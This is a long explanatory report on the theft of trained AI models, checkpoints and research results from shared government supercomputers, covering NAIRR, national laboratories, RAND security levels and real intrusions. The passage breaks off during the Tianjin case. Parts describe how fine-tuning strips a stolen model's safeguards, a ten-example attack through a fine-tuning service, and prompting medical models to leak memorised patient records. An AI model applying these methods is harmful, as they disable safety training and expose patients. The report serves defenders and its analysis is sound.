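# Theft of trained AI models and research results from shared government computing systems

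## What a shared government computing system is and what it stores

A shared research system is a publicly funded computing system on which many separate groups run their own work. Scientists have long used these systems to simulate weather, materials and nuclear reactions, and many groups now use them to train AI models. The two main examples in the United States are the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models owned by many providers, and the supercomputers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

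A trained model on one of these machines is a set of files. Anyone who copies the files has the model, and the owner may not notice because the originals stay in place. Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of files or information out of a system. In model extraction, the thief sends a running model many queries and builds an imitation from its answers, without copying the files. Much of the published advice on preventing either assumes a commercial AI company with one employer, one network and one security team. The users of a shared research system work for many employers, and NAIRR's machines also have many owners.

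### Weights, checkpoints and research products

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts these values repeatedly until the outputs are good, and the resulting values are the model weights. Running the model requires the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation. Architectures often follow published designs, so in practice the weights are the part worth stealing. Someone who has them can run the model, study it or train it further without paying for the original training.

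Large training runs last days or weeks, and processors fail during that time. The training program therefore saves its progress at intervals as checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a file or set of files holding the model's weights at that moment. A long run can leave dozens of checkpoints on disk. Each is a working model, and the late ones may be nearly as good as the final one.

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes each one occupies. The usual format uses 2 bytes per parameter, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model occupy 14 billion bytes, or 14 gigabytes (GB).

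| Parameters | Compressed, half a byte each | Usual format, 2 bytes each | Full training state, about 14 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 14 GB | 98 GB |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 GB | 980 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2 TB | 14 TB |

The right-hand column includes everything a program needs to resume training where it left off. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter, typically at 4 bytes each, and many set-ups also keep a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight. With the 2-byte weight itself, the total is 14 bytes per parameter. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2-byte weights, and he can round those to half a byte each with some loss of quality. A defender who assumes that a thief must copy all of a 980 GB checkpoint folder therefore overestimates the amount of data by a factor of between 7 and 28.

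A model's size doesn't make it stand out either. Supercomputer file systems have capacities measured in petabytes, and some reach exabytes, according to *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST. A 70-billion-parameter model in the usual format fills about 0.014% of one petabyte.

In this report, "research products" means everything else that a project produces: results, code, curated data, training recipes and unpublished findings. A curated dataset can take up terabytes, while a training recipe (which data to use, in what order and with which settings) may fit on a page even if it took a group a year to find.

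### NAIRR: many owners, one coordinator

NAIRR began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to form a task force in consultation with the White House science office. NSF funds much of American academic research. The task force's twelve members, from universities, government and private organisations, started work in June 2021. Their final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Most of the money would go to computing, data and software run by universities, federally funded centres and companies. The report also called for at least one machine able to train models with 1 trillion parameters, the size in the bottom row of the table above.

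The Task Force divided the system into two zones. NAIRR-Open would follow open-science practices, with a single sign-on and access simple enough for classroom use. NAIRR-Secure would consist of one or more secure enclaves, which are separate parts of the system with stricter rules on who can enter and what can leave. A specialised provider would run the secure zone, monitor it and be responsible for its compliance.

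The zone a project needs depends on its data. The Task Force's examples for the secure zone are health records and sensitive government information, which laws and regulations already protect. By that test, a model trained on public text could belong in the open zone even if it would be very valuable to a thief. The Task Force called AI research "a high-value target", but it did not base the boundary between its zones on that risk.

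NSF opened a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, who contributed computing time, data, models and tools in kind. In September 2025, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids for an operations centre that would turn the pilot into a lasting resource. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that the San Diego Supercomputer Center, in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, had won the award of $35 million over five years. By then, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, by NSF's count.

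Under NSF's call for bids, the operations centre may not spend the award on buying or running the machines on which researchers train models, or on competitions to choose which resources join. It must establish "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources". The operations centre therefore writes the requirements, while each resource provider, meaning the centre, agency or company that owns and runs a machine or service, has to secure its own. A programme office inside NSF oversees the operations centre.

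It is unclear how much force those requirements will have. The Task Force wanted its coordinating body to have authority over the security configuration of every machine and to recommend when a machine should leave the programme. NSF's call schedules milestones for the first two years, but none of them mentions security, and neither do the seven tasks in UC San Diego's announcement. Limited funding may also weaken the requirements. The award is about $7 million a year, compared with the $55 million to $65 million that the Task Force estimated for coordination, though its estimate covered a wider set of duties. Private partners donate their resources, which probably makes it harder to hold them to a rule they dislike. For now, anyone who wants to know how well NAIRR protects a particular model has to ask the provider that stores it.

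### The national laboratories and the Genesis Mission

Lines of responsibility are shorter at the national laboratories, since each laboratory runs its own machines for the Department of Energy. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an undated analysis from a Washington think tank, names two of the supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, and describes Los Alamos running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado for national security research. If a commercial model runs on a laboratory's machine, its weights have to be in that machine's memory. The laboratory then has to protect a company's property as well as its own scientists' work, and the company's files may well be more valuable.

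Classified nuclear weapons systems sit on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. But according to CSIS, AI training pipelines, modelling clusters and the areas where staff prepare data are often in less restricted environments. The analysis followed the 2025 federal AI Action Plan and describes arrangements at that time, so it is weak evidence about which commercial models the laboratories host in late 2026.

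The laboratories have since become the core of a larger program, the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort led by the Department of Energy to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Its central component, the American Science and Security Platform, will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects.

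Eleven companies have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Nvidia accounts for $1 billion of that and OpenAI for $200 million; Anthropic and Google are also contributing. More companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the initial 278 team awards, and more than a dozen federal agencies have joined the programme. If the credits pay for time on the companies' own clouds, as such credits usually do, a Genesis project's data and checkpoints may at times be stored on machines that no laboratory controls.

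Some of what these systems produce will be public by design. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) describes a plan for models whose weights anyone may download, in line with a general federal preference for open release.

### One training job, from login to checkpoint

Supercomputers vary, but most share a basic layout, which Guo and colleagues divide into four zones: access, management, computing and storage. Following one job through all four is the easiest way to see where a model's files go. Suppose a graduate student wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model. She belongs to a project, which here means a group of users with its own storage and allocation of computing time.

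She starts in the access zone, the only zone connected directly to outside networks. From her laptop she connects to a login node, the machine through which users enter a supercomputer. It checks her identity and gives her a command line. Other users on the node can often see which commands she runs and which jobs she submits. Her training data comes in through a data transfer node, a machine reserved for moving large files in and out. An ordinary firewall would slow this traffic badly, so many sites use a layout called a Science DMZ, a separate part of the network built for bulk transfers, with lighter filtering.

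To start the training, the student has to submit a short script to the scheduler, the program that decides when and where each job runs. The script requests, say, 64 graphics processors for three days. The scheduler sits in the management zone, along with the system's logs, its configuration records and the services that keep track of identities. Ordinary users can send the scheduler commands but cannot log in to the servers behind it. Administrators can log in, usually through an extra checkpoint machine or a private network connection with its own login. Because the scheduler acts on behalf of every user, it needs permissions that no single user has.

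When the student's turn comes, her job starts on a set of compute nodes in the computing zone. These resemble ordinary servers with graphics processors added, and very fast specialised networks connect them so that they can work as one machine. Some have no disks of their own. Administrators install the same basic software on all of them from the management zone. The student adds her own code and the open-source libraries it depends on, perhaps packed together in a container. The model's weights are now in the graphics processors' memory, where they change many times a minute. Another project probably used those processors an hour earlier, and a different one will use them next. Guo and colleagues recommend wiping the memory between jobs, because a finished job can leave data behind.

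Every few hours the program writes a checkpoint to the storage zone. On some systems the checkpoint goes first to a burst buffer, a fast intermediate store that lets the calculation resume quickly, and then to the parallel file system. The parallel file system spreads each file over many disks and can move up to terabytes of data per second. It is scratch space, and some sites delete files there once they reach a certain age, so the student copies her best checkpoints to campaign storage, which keeps data for years, or to an archive, which keeps it for decades. Then she downloads a copy to her university through the data transfer node.

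A researcher's 14 GB model may end up stored in five or six places, under different retention rules. On the parallel file system, the only barrier between her files and another project's is often file permissions, which set who may read or change a file, and the operating systems that enforce them.

### Why it differs from a company's network

A shared supercomputer may have to enforce several security policies at once, unlike a company that can apply one policy to all its employees, because a class exercise, a hospital dataset and an unreleased model can all be on it in the same week. Its users answer to their own universities and employers. Guo and colleagues point out that administrators' privileges on the computer cannot in practice be separated from control over the storage attached to it. A project that keeps its model weights there is therefore trusting the site's administrators with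 them, unless it encrypts the files with a key that only its members hold.

Sites buy these machines for performance, so they devote little capacity to security tools, and many users value security only as long as it does not slow their work. The tools also work poorly on systems this large. Malware scanners built for laptops cannot scan a petabyte in reasonable time, and they slow everyone's jobs by reading so much data. Software that preserves a disk for investigators works on one server but is impractical on thousands of nodes. Backups, which are routine in companies, are often missing because the data is too large and a second machine is too expensive.

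These systems are also meant to be open. Researchers have to be able to bring their own software, which depends on other software in turn; Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining package that relies on 150 others. In its call for bids, NSF asks the NAIRR operations centre to set its security requirements while emphasising "openness, reciprocity, and transparency". The Task Force went further and recommended a public register of projects, listing each team, its data, its methods, and what it expects to deliver and when. The register would provide accountability that taxpayers can fairly expect, but a thief could also use it to learn which groups are training something of interest and roughly when they will finish.

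Guo and colleagues, who come from national laboratories, universities, the military and a cloud company, write from experience and do not count how many sites share each weakness. They report that login and data transfer nodes behave much like ordinary company servers, so ordinary security tools work on them. Large files normally leave the system through these nodes. Some sites also let compute nodes reach the internet through a relay, usually so that jobs can download software, and this gives large files another way out.

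## Deciding which models and results need protection

Strict controls slow research, so a project has to decide which files need more than ordinary protection. Training cost is a poor guide. A model that cost a few hundred dollars to train may contain patients' medical records. An expensive model may be worth almost nothing to a thief because it will be free to download next month.

### What a thief gains

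A thief's most obvious gain is avoiding the cost of training. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a security researcher at the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). These models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs explains why model weights attract thieves.

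Stealing most models on a shared research system would save a thief far less. The graduate student in the previous section used 64 processors for three days, or 4,608 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, her run cost about $14,000. The saving also shrinks with time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that better training methods halved the computing needed for language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, matching her model would cost about $1,750 in two years, even if processor prices did not fall.

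Whether this loss of value matters depends on what the thief wants. Nevo accepted that a stolen model loses value in a race between countries, though he thought it could still give the thief years of advantage. He worried more about misuse, because someone who can do serious harm with a model can still do it after a better one comes out.

Companies try to prevent such harm by training their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief with the weights can remove this safeguard by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a small set of examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), dozens of fine-tuning steps have consistently been enough to undo the best available safeguards, including those designed to resist tampering. The thief also escapes any monitoring by running the model on his own machines.

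An attacker can also remove a model's safeguards without stealing it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers without access to a model's weights compromised its safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using as few as ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Another option is to start with a freely downloadable model. Stealing a model to remove its safeguards makes sense only if it can do something dangerous that the available ones can't. Few models trained on academic allocations are likely to meet that condition, but a company's unreleased model might.

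A defensive model can be valuable to a thief even if it is small and cheap. If a group trains a model to recognise malicious software or spot misuse of another AI system, an attacker who has its weights can test as many variations as he likes in private until one gets past. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* lists this among the Alan Turing Institute's reasons for worrying about university research. Once the attacker finds a variation that works, everyone who relies on the detector is exposed, and its owner may not notice because it still catches ordinary attacks. Publishing the weights would give attackers the same help, so the group has to decide whether to release them before it decides how to guard them.

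Unpublished findings are worth less to a thief as publication approaches. A rival who copies a draft and its data a year before publication can use the result for that year or publish it first, but the same files are worth very little a week before publication.

### Patient records inside a model

A model can memorise passages of its training data and repeat them in response to the right prompt. This seldom matters to a defender if the training data was public text, but the weights of a model trained on patient records hold a partial copy of those records.

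Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested how much an outsider would have to know about a patient to get such passages out (*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, 2026). They further trained an open model with 9 billion parameters on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors, then prompted it with increasing amounts of information about individual patients. Given only details such as age, gender, occupation and marital status, the model did about as well as chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. Given what appears on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), it repeated passages from that patient's notes in 95.9% of its answers. The passages came from 2.8 different notes on average, so details of one appointment brought out text from others.

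The model also revealed diagnoses without copying the text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Scores on the same test were 0.29 and 0.32 lower for similar patients whose notes the model had never seen, so most of the leak came from memorised records rather than educated guessing.

These results are closer to a worst case than an average one. The notes still identified the patients, and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis. The researchers tested the model before its further training as a chatbot, which might have suppressed some of the copying. Template language, such as lists of normal findings, made up 36% of the memorised text.

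Further training doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 87% of the content that models memorised from medical texts remained after fine-tuning on new medical tasks. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models regenerated 3,192 items of legally protected health information, and a manual review of 200 outputs found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships. The researchers prompted the models with the opening of a patient's note, which few outsiders would have.

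A project can measure the risk in its own model before deciding how to protect it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) describes six tests for models trained on coded health records. Two of them help distinguish a model that remembers a particular patient from one that has learned how a disease usually develops.

NIH, the main US funder of medical research, treats the parameters of some generative AI models as a derivative of their training data. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) covers models trained on human genetic data that is available only by application. Researchers may share the parameters only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and may not keep them after the project closes. NIH has since described these limits as a temporary pause while it collects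 public comments. The rule doesn't cover models trained on doctors' notes, but a project with such a model could sensibly adopt it as a default.

### The owner keeps a copy

When someone copies a model, the group that trained it still has the model and does not have to pay to train it again. The group loses only what depended on other people not having a copy, such as first publication, a patent, sales, or the ability to keep a promise to patients or a partner.

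The thief's gain and the owner's loss can therefore be very different. Someone who copies the graduate student's model saves $14,000, but the student loses almost nothing if she was about to release it anyway. A criminal who copies a medical model along with a thousand other files may never learn what it contains, but the hospital has still lost control of its patients' records. The patients bear most of that loss, and they had no say in the project's security.

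A defender needs to estimate both what a thief would gain and how much a theft would harm the owner and everyone else. The thief's gain indicates how hard someone will try, and so how likely a theft is. The harm determines how much it is worth spending to prevent one. A project team that considers only its own loss will underprotect other people's data.

### Why knowledge is harder to guard than a file

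Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study algorithmic insights, which they define as new techniques and know-how that make AI systems substantially better or cheaper. The training recipe from the previous section is one example. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights and raw datasets.

Stolen weights give a thief one model that is useful immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains from then on. RAND's example of such a technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Anyone who stole it before publication would have needed processors, data and skilled engineers to use it. A thief without these gets more from the weights, or has to sell the technique to someone who can use it.

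An owner can keep a model's weights on a few servers, but the recipe for building the model may be in code, draft papers, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. A limit on outgoing data could delay the theft of a large model by days, but it would not stop a page of text. Even very valuable ideas can be short. Experts at RAND's workshop observed that the attention mechanism behind today's language models was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

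The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways someone could obtain an insight without permission. Most come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones include former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, and drawing information out of a researcher in conversation. Twenty experts contributed through a workshop in May 2025 and related exercises. They judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including tricking staff, using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. They worried most about spying through people. The study doesn't count how often each method has succeeded.

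RAND also defines five insight security levels, parallel to its SL1 to SL5 scale for weights. Each insight level includes the measures from the corresponding weight level and adds others.

| Insight security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key computers |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted disks, sharing only with teams that need the information, exit procedures for leavers |
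| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring of unusual staff behaviour |
| 4 | Most state operations | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote for leading AI companies and take no position on which insights to keep secret. A university group could probably manage level 1 and most of level 2. Level 3 would be much harder, since students often work on their own laptops and move between institutions. Securing the supercomputer can't fix this, because much of the knowledge is kept elsewhere. If publication is safe, publishing sooner may be the most practical response for a group that has a valuable technique but can't reach level 3, because it shortens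 the time in which the technique can be stolen.

### How exposed university research is

In April 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, published a report on threats to British AI research. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*, the institute named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the most serious threats. It warned that hostile states want sensitive training data as well as models, because the data could reveal something about defence planning.

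Much of the report concerns ordinary academic incentives. Journals often reject papers submitted without data and code, and researchers share early work informally with colleagues elsewhere. Anyone who wants security advice has to deal with several government departments, and the guidance isn't binding, so following it takes time and brings little reward. Individual academics often have to judge the risks of their own projects before anyone can say what the work will lead to. Short budgets also tempt universities to accept doubtful funding and researchers to take better-paid jobs with organisations that may exploit what they know.

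*Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) is Cardiff University's statement on a report the university helped produce, which makes 13 recommendations. One would make accredited security training for new staff and research students a condition of grants. Another asks the government for regular guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk partners. The report also calls for universities to assess the risks of AI research before publishing it, and for the government to provide case studies of threats that were intercepted or disrupted.

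Researchers would benefit from those case studies, because there is little public evidence about thefts of AI in particular. ITPro mentions the report alongside a 2023 attack on the University of Manchester, an MI5 briefing to university heads in April 2024, and a warning from Microsoft that almost half of British higher education institutions faced breaches or cyberattacks every week. These examples show that universities are under attack, but they don't establish that anyone has stolen a trained model from one. The account of academic incentives is stronger, and it probably applies to American users of NAIRR too, since journals and informal collaborations cross borders.

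A shared research system could act on the training recommendation without waiting for universities. The NAIRR Task Force wanted every user to complete yearly training on privacy and civil rights before getting access. A short course on recognising sensitive models and findings would fit within that requirement.

### Does theft matter if the work will be public anyway?

Many academics do not think their research needs protection. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites an analysis in which only a minority of academics saw research as under threat. The commentary's author, who writes from a security point of view, has often heard variants of "I'd be happy if the North Koreans stole my research" and regards them as a way of avoiding the subject.

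Taxpayers fund research so that other people can use the results. If a group is going to publish its model, data and code, theft only gives someone early access to them. Controls take up every honest user's time, and they are especially hard on the students and small colleges that NAIRR exists to serve.

The Task Force largely built its plan on this view. It wanted NAIRR's operator and resource providers to adopt an open-source principle for products developed with federal money, and expected research products to be free to all once they were "reasonably mature and documented". The only exceptions to the open-source requirement were for small businesses using NAIRR under two federal programmes that fund their research, and for cases involving protected data.

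The argument holds for most projects, and ordinary protection is enough for them. It fails when its premise is false, and the Task Force's wording suggests two such situations. First, early disclosure of work that isn't yet mature may harm its owner, and the harm grows with the time left until publication. Second, protected data will never be made public, so a model that has memorised it won't be either.

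The argument also doesn't cover models owned by partner companies. Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that NAIRR has linked with researchers. The open-source principle doesn't apply to a model that a company trained with its own money, because federal funding didn't produce it. The company may sell access for years without releasing the weights.

The Task Force's exceptions don't mention research that would be dangerous to publish. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, advises researchers to identify projects with both civilian and military uses and to keep sensitive data separate. If a group withholds a model because of that review or the Turing Institute's proposed assessment before publication, it can no longer use planned publication as a reason not to protect the model.

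Anyone who asks for strict controls should therefore have to show that the asset will go unpublished for a long time, involves protected data, has a private owner or would be dangerous to release. If none of these applies, the project should stay in the open zone.

### Three protection decisions

The three cases below are hypothetical. The first two assume $3 per processor-hour and count only the final training run.

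| Assumption | Language model | Medical model | Company model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost | $14,000 | About $340 | $500 million |
| Time until the weights are public | Two weeks | Never | Never; paid access starts in six months |
| Training data | Public text | Identifiable doctors' notes | The company's private data |

**A language model due for release in two weeks.** The graduate student's group will release the weights, code and recipe for her 7-billion-parameter model together, so a thief would gain only two weeks of early access. The group could lose credit for a new idea if a rival published first, but a draft paper would help that rival more than the weights would. Earlier checkpoints may lack the final model's safeguards, but this hardly matters because anyone who downloads the final model can remove those safeguards.

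Someone who altered the weights before release would do more damage than someone who copied them, since every later user would download the altered version. The group should therefore check that the file it uploads is identical to the one training produced.

The model needs only ordinary protection, meaning secure logins and files that only project members can read, without a secure enclave. If testing before release reveals a dangerous ability and the group cancels the release, it should move the model to stricter storage the same day.

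**A medical model trained on restricted records.** Suppose a hospital group repeats the training that Ronaghi and colleagues did, with 9 billion parameters and three passes through 1 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, this takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. A modern processor running at 400 trillion operations a second would need about 112 hours, which costs roughly $340. A defender who ranked the three models by computing cost would put this one last.

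The possible harm is much larger. A prompt need only include the details on an appointment reminder, which a relative or billing clerk may have, and patients can't make a disclosed HIV diagnosis private again. Removing names from the notes before training would lower the risk, but other details can still identify people.

The group decides to protect the weights as strictly as the records. Every checkpoint stays in the secure enclave with the notes, and the group deletes all the checkpoints when the project ends. It also can't offer the model to the public through a website, because Ronaghi and colleagues got their results from prompts alone. The training code can be public if it contains no patient text, and summary results can leave the enclave after someone has checked them.

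**A company's unreleased model at a national laboratory.** Suppose a company lends a laboratory a model that cost $500 million to train. In six months, the company will start selling access to the model but keep the weights private. At RAND's rate of improvement, a competitor would need about $300 million to match the model at launch and about $63 million two years after the loan, so a thief would still gain a great deal long after the launch. The thief could also remove the safeguards from a model that nobody outside the company and the laboratory has had a chance to study.

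CSIS describes unreleased model weights as high-value targets, especially for countries with less computing power than the United States. It also warns that at the weapons laboratories, an intruder looking for a company's model might come across information related to nuclear weapons, or the government might mistake commercial spying for preparation to attack nuclear systems. These laboratories therefore have their own reasons to prevent theft, beyond their duty to the company.

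The laboratory should give the weights its strongest protection and keep them on a separate part of the system with as few administrators as possible. This protection should at least match what the company requires for the same weights on its own machines. If the laboratory can't meet that standard, it shouldn't host them. Its scientists can instead use the model through the company's service for work that is allowed to leave the laboratory, and a less valuable model on site for the rest.

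## Choosing which attackers to plan for

Even when a laboratory gives a company's model its strongest protection, it has to decide which attackers to stop. Controls that stop a student guessing passwords won't stop an intelligence service. Stricter controls might, but they would make a machine useless for a class exercise. The laboratory has to choose the most capable attacker worth planning for and accept that a stronger one will probably get in.

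### RAND's five classes of attacker

The usual scale for this choice comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attacks of class 3 or lower.

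The resources in this table are the ones Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse in their work on algorithmic insights. The examples are hypothetical.

| Class and matching level | Resources behind one attack | Example on a research system |
|---|---|---|
| 1: amateurs (SL1) | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist tries leaked passwords on a login node |
| 2: professionals looking for easy targets (SL2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A hacker searches universities for outdated software and finds a data transfer node |
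| 3: organised criminals and insiders (SL3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | A gang steals a hospital project's files for ransom, or a departing administrator copies a company's weights |
| 4: standard operations by leading states (SL4) | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million | An intelligence service goes through a software supplier to reach an unreleased model |
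| 5: top-priority operations by the strongest states (SL5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A state recruits laboratory staff and tampers with equipment before delivery |

State attackers also have advantages that a criminal can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Class 4 operations are routine for them. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run more than 100 a year.

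RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations, and concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. A claim that a system has reached SL4 therefore depends much more on expert judgement than a claim that it has reached SL2.

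RAND wrote for companies with the most advanced models and assumed that the weights would take up terabytes. Copying that much data is easier to notice than copying the graduate student's 7-billion-parameter model, which takes up 14 GB. Defenders of most research systems therefore don't have this advantage.

RAND's treatment of insiders is a bigger problem. Its class 2 attacker starts with no access to the organisation, and SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. On a shared research system, every user already has an account, and most users work for someone other than the machine's owner. A dishonest member of one project can run programs on the same machines as a project he is targeting, even though he has no right to read that project's files. A resource provider that chooses SL2 because it worries only about ordinary hackers will still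 need some of the SL3 measures against insiders.

Comparing RAND's budgets with the cost of training a model also gives a rough check on who would try to steal it. It makes little sense to spend $1 million stealing a model that costs $14,000 to train. The check is rough because states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them much less than the full budget in the table, and because an intruder may want something other than the model.

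### What intruders have done so far

Public cases are a useful test of these classes. None of the five below is a confirmed theft of model weights.

| Case | Way in | Duration | Taken | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, UK, 2020 | Login nodes | Unclear | Unclear | Confirmed intrusion |
| Medical research university, US, 2023–2025 | REDCap web server; exact method unknown | About 26 months | Passwords and selected emails | Google investigated and confirmed it |
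| Tianjin supercomputing centre, China, probably 2025 | VPN, according to the seller | Six months, according to the seller | 10 petabytes, according to the seller | Alleged |
| Lengau, South Africa, 2026 | Unknown in June 2026 | Unclear | Login details and keys appear affected | The operator confirmed the intrusion |
| Linwei Ding at Google, US, 2022–2023 | His access as an employee | About a year of copying | More than 2,000 pages | Trade-secret conviction, under appeal |

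ARCHER was one of Britain's most powerful academic supercomputers. An attack on its login nodes in May 2020 cut off its users and forced administrators to replace every password and SSH key (Corfield, 2020, *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER’s login nodes exploited in cyber-attack*). An SSH key is a file that lets a user log in without a password. Several other European supercomputers went offline the same month. Researchers often have accounts at more than one centre, so a key stolen at one site may also work at another.

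A similar attack hit Lengau, South Africa's flagship research supercomputer, at the end of May 2026. Users noticed poor performance, and the operators shut down the compute nodes and reinstalled their software, according to The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA’s supercomputer offline*. The state research council that runs the machine said the breach appeared to affect user credentials and authentication keys. It had found no evidence that the intruders had compromised research data, but it was still investigating how they got in.

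That is limited reassurance so early in an investigation. Someone who logs in with a stolen key appears in the system as the key's owner and can read the same files. Unless the site records which files each account opens, the operators may never find out whether the intruder copied any.

Neither report explains what the attackers wanted. The Citizen points out that supercomputers attract criminals for their processing power as well as their research. A defender who considers only model thieves will therefore underestimate how many people are trying to get in. An intruder who came for processor time may also find a project's weights and sell them.

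### Two years inside a medical research university

In September 2023, intruders compromised a medical research institution's server running REDCap, web software that medical researchers use to build databases and surveys. They remained active there until November 2025. The main account is *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, by three Google security researchers (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026), which places the victim in North America. *A hidden hand in the research lab* (2026), by UT Austin RSOC, a security centre serving public institutions in Texas, identifies the victim as a US university. It also says the intrusion lasted more than 14 months, but the dates it gives are 26 months apart.

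Google couldn't confirm how the group first got in. On several targets, investigators saw it looking for old versions of REDCap, which administrators can leave running beside the current one. Three months after getting in, the group installed malware that survived each software upgrade and recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in. More than a year after the break-in, it used those passwords to reach an administrator account on the internal network. It then set up an email rule that silently copied messages containing chosen words to an outside account.

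The chosen words covered military strategy, advanced technology and medical research, and Google lists AI among the group's interests. The emails could have included unpublished findings or training recipes, but Whitsell and colleagues don't describe their contents or report that the group took a trained model. The case is good evidence that someone is patiently collecting research products from universities, but much weaker evidence of interest in model weights.

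Google attributes the intrusion with high confidence to a group it tracks as UNC6508, based on shared infrastructure, the same malware and similar targets. It also links the group to China, partly because the group's interests match those of the Chinese state. That match is less direct evidence than the malware.

The group used custom malware, worked patiently for more than two years and had victims across the United States and Canada, so the operation probably belongs in class 4. But the group depended on weaknesses that a class 2 attacker could also have used. Whitsell and colleagues recommend removing old software, using different passwords on different systems and requiring a second proof of identity at login (multifactor authentication), which RAND includes in SL1.

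Basic measures are worth having against states too, because they close off the easiest routes. But they wouldn't have been enough on their own, since a group willing to collect passwords for a year would probably have kept looking for another way in.

### The alleged theft from Tianjin

In February 2026, an account called FlamingChina posted samples of files that it said came from China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies (Yee, CNN, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*). Someone claiming to be the attacker told Marc Hofer, a security researcher who writes the blog NetAskari, that he had entered through a compromised VPN and used a network of automated programs to copy 10 petabytes of data over about six months.

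CNN couldn't verify this account, but several experts who examined the samples thought they were genuine. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, called them "exactly what I would expect to see from the supercomputing center", partly because they came from a wide range of clients. Hofer obtained several gigabytes, including screenshots of internal directories, login details, radar test data and weapons simulations.

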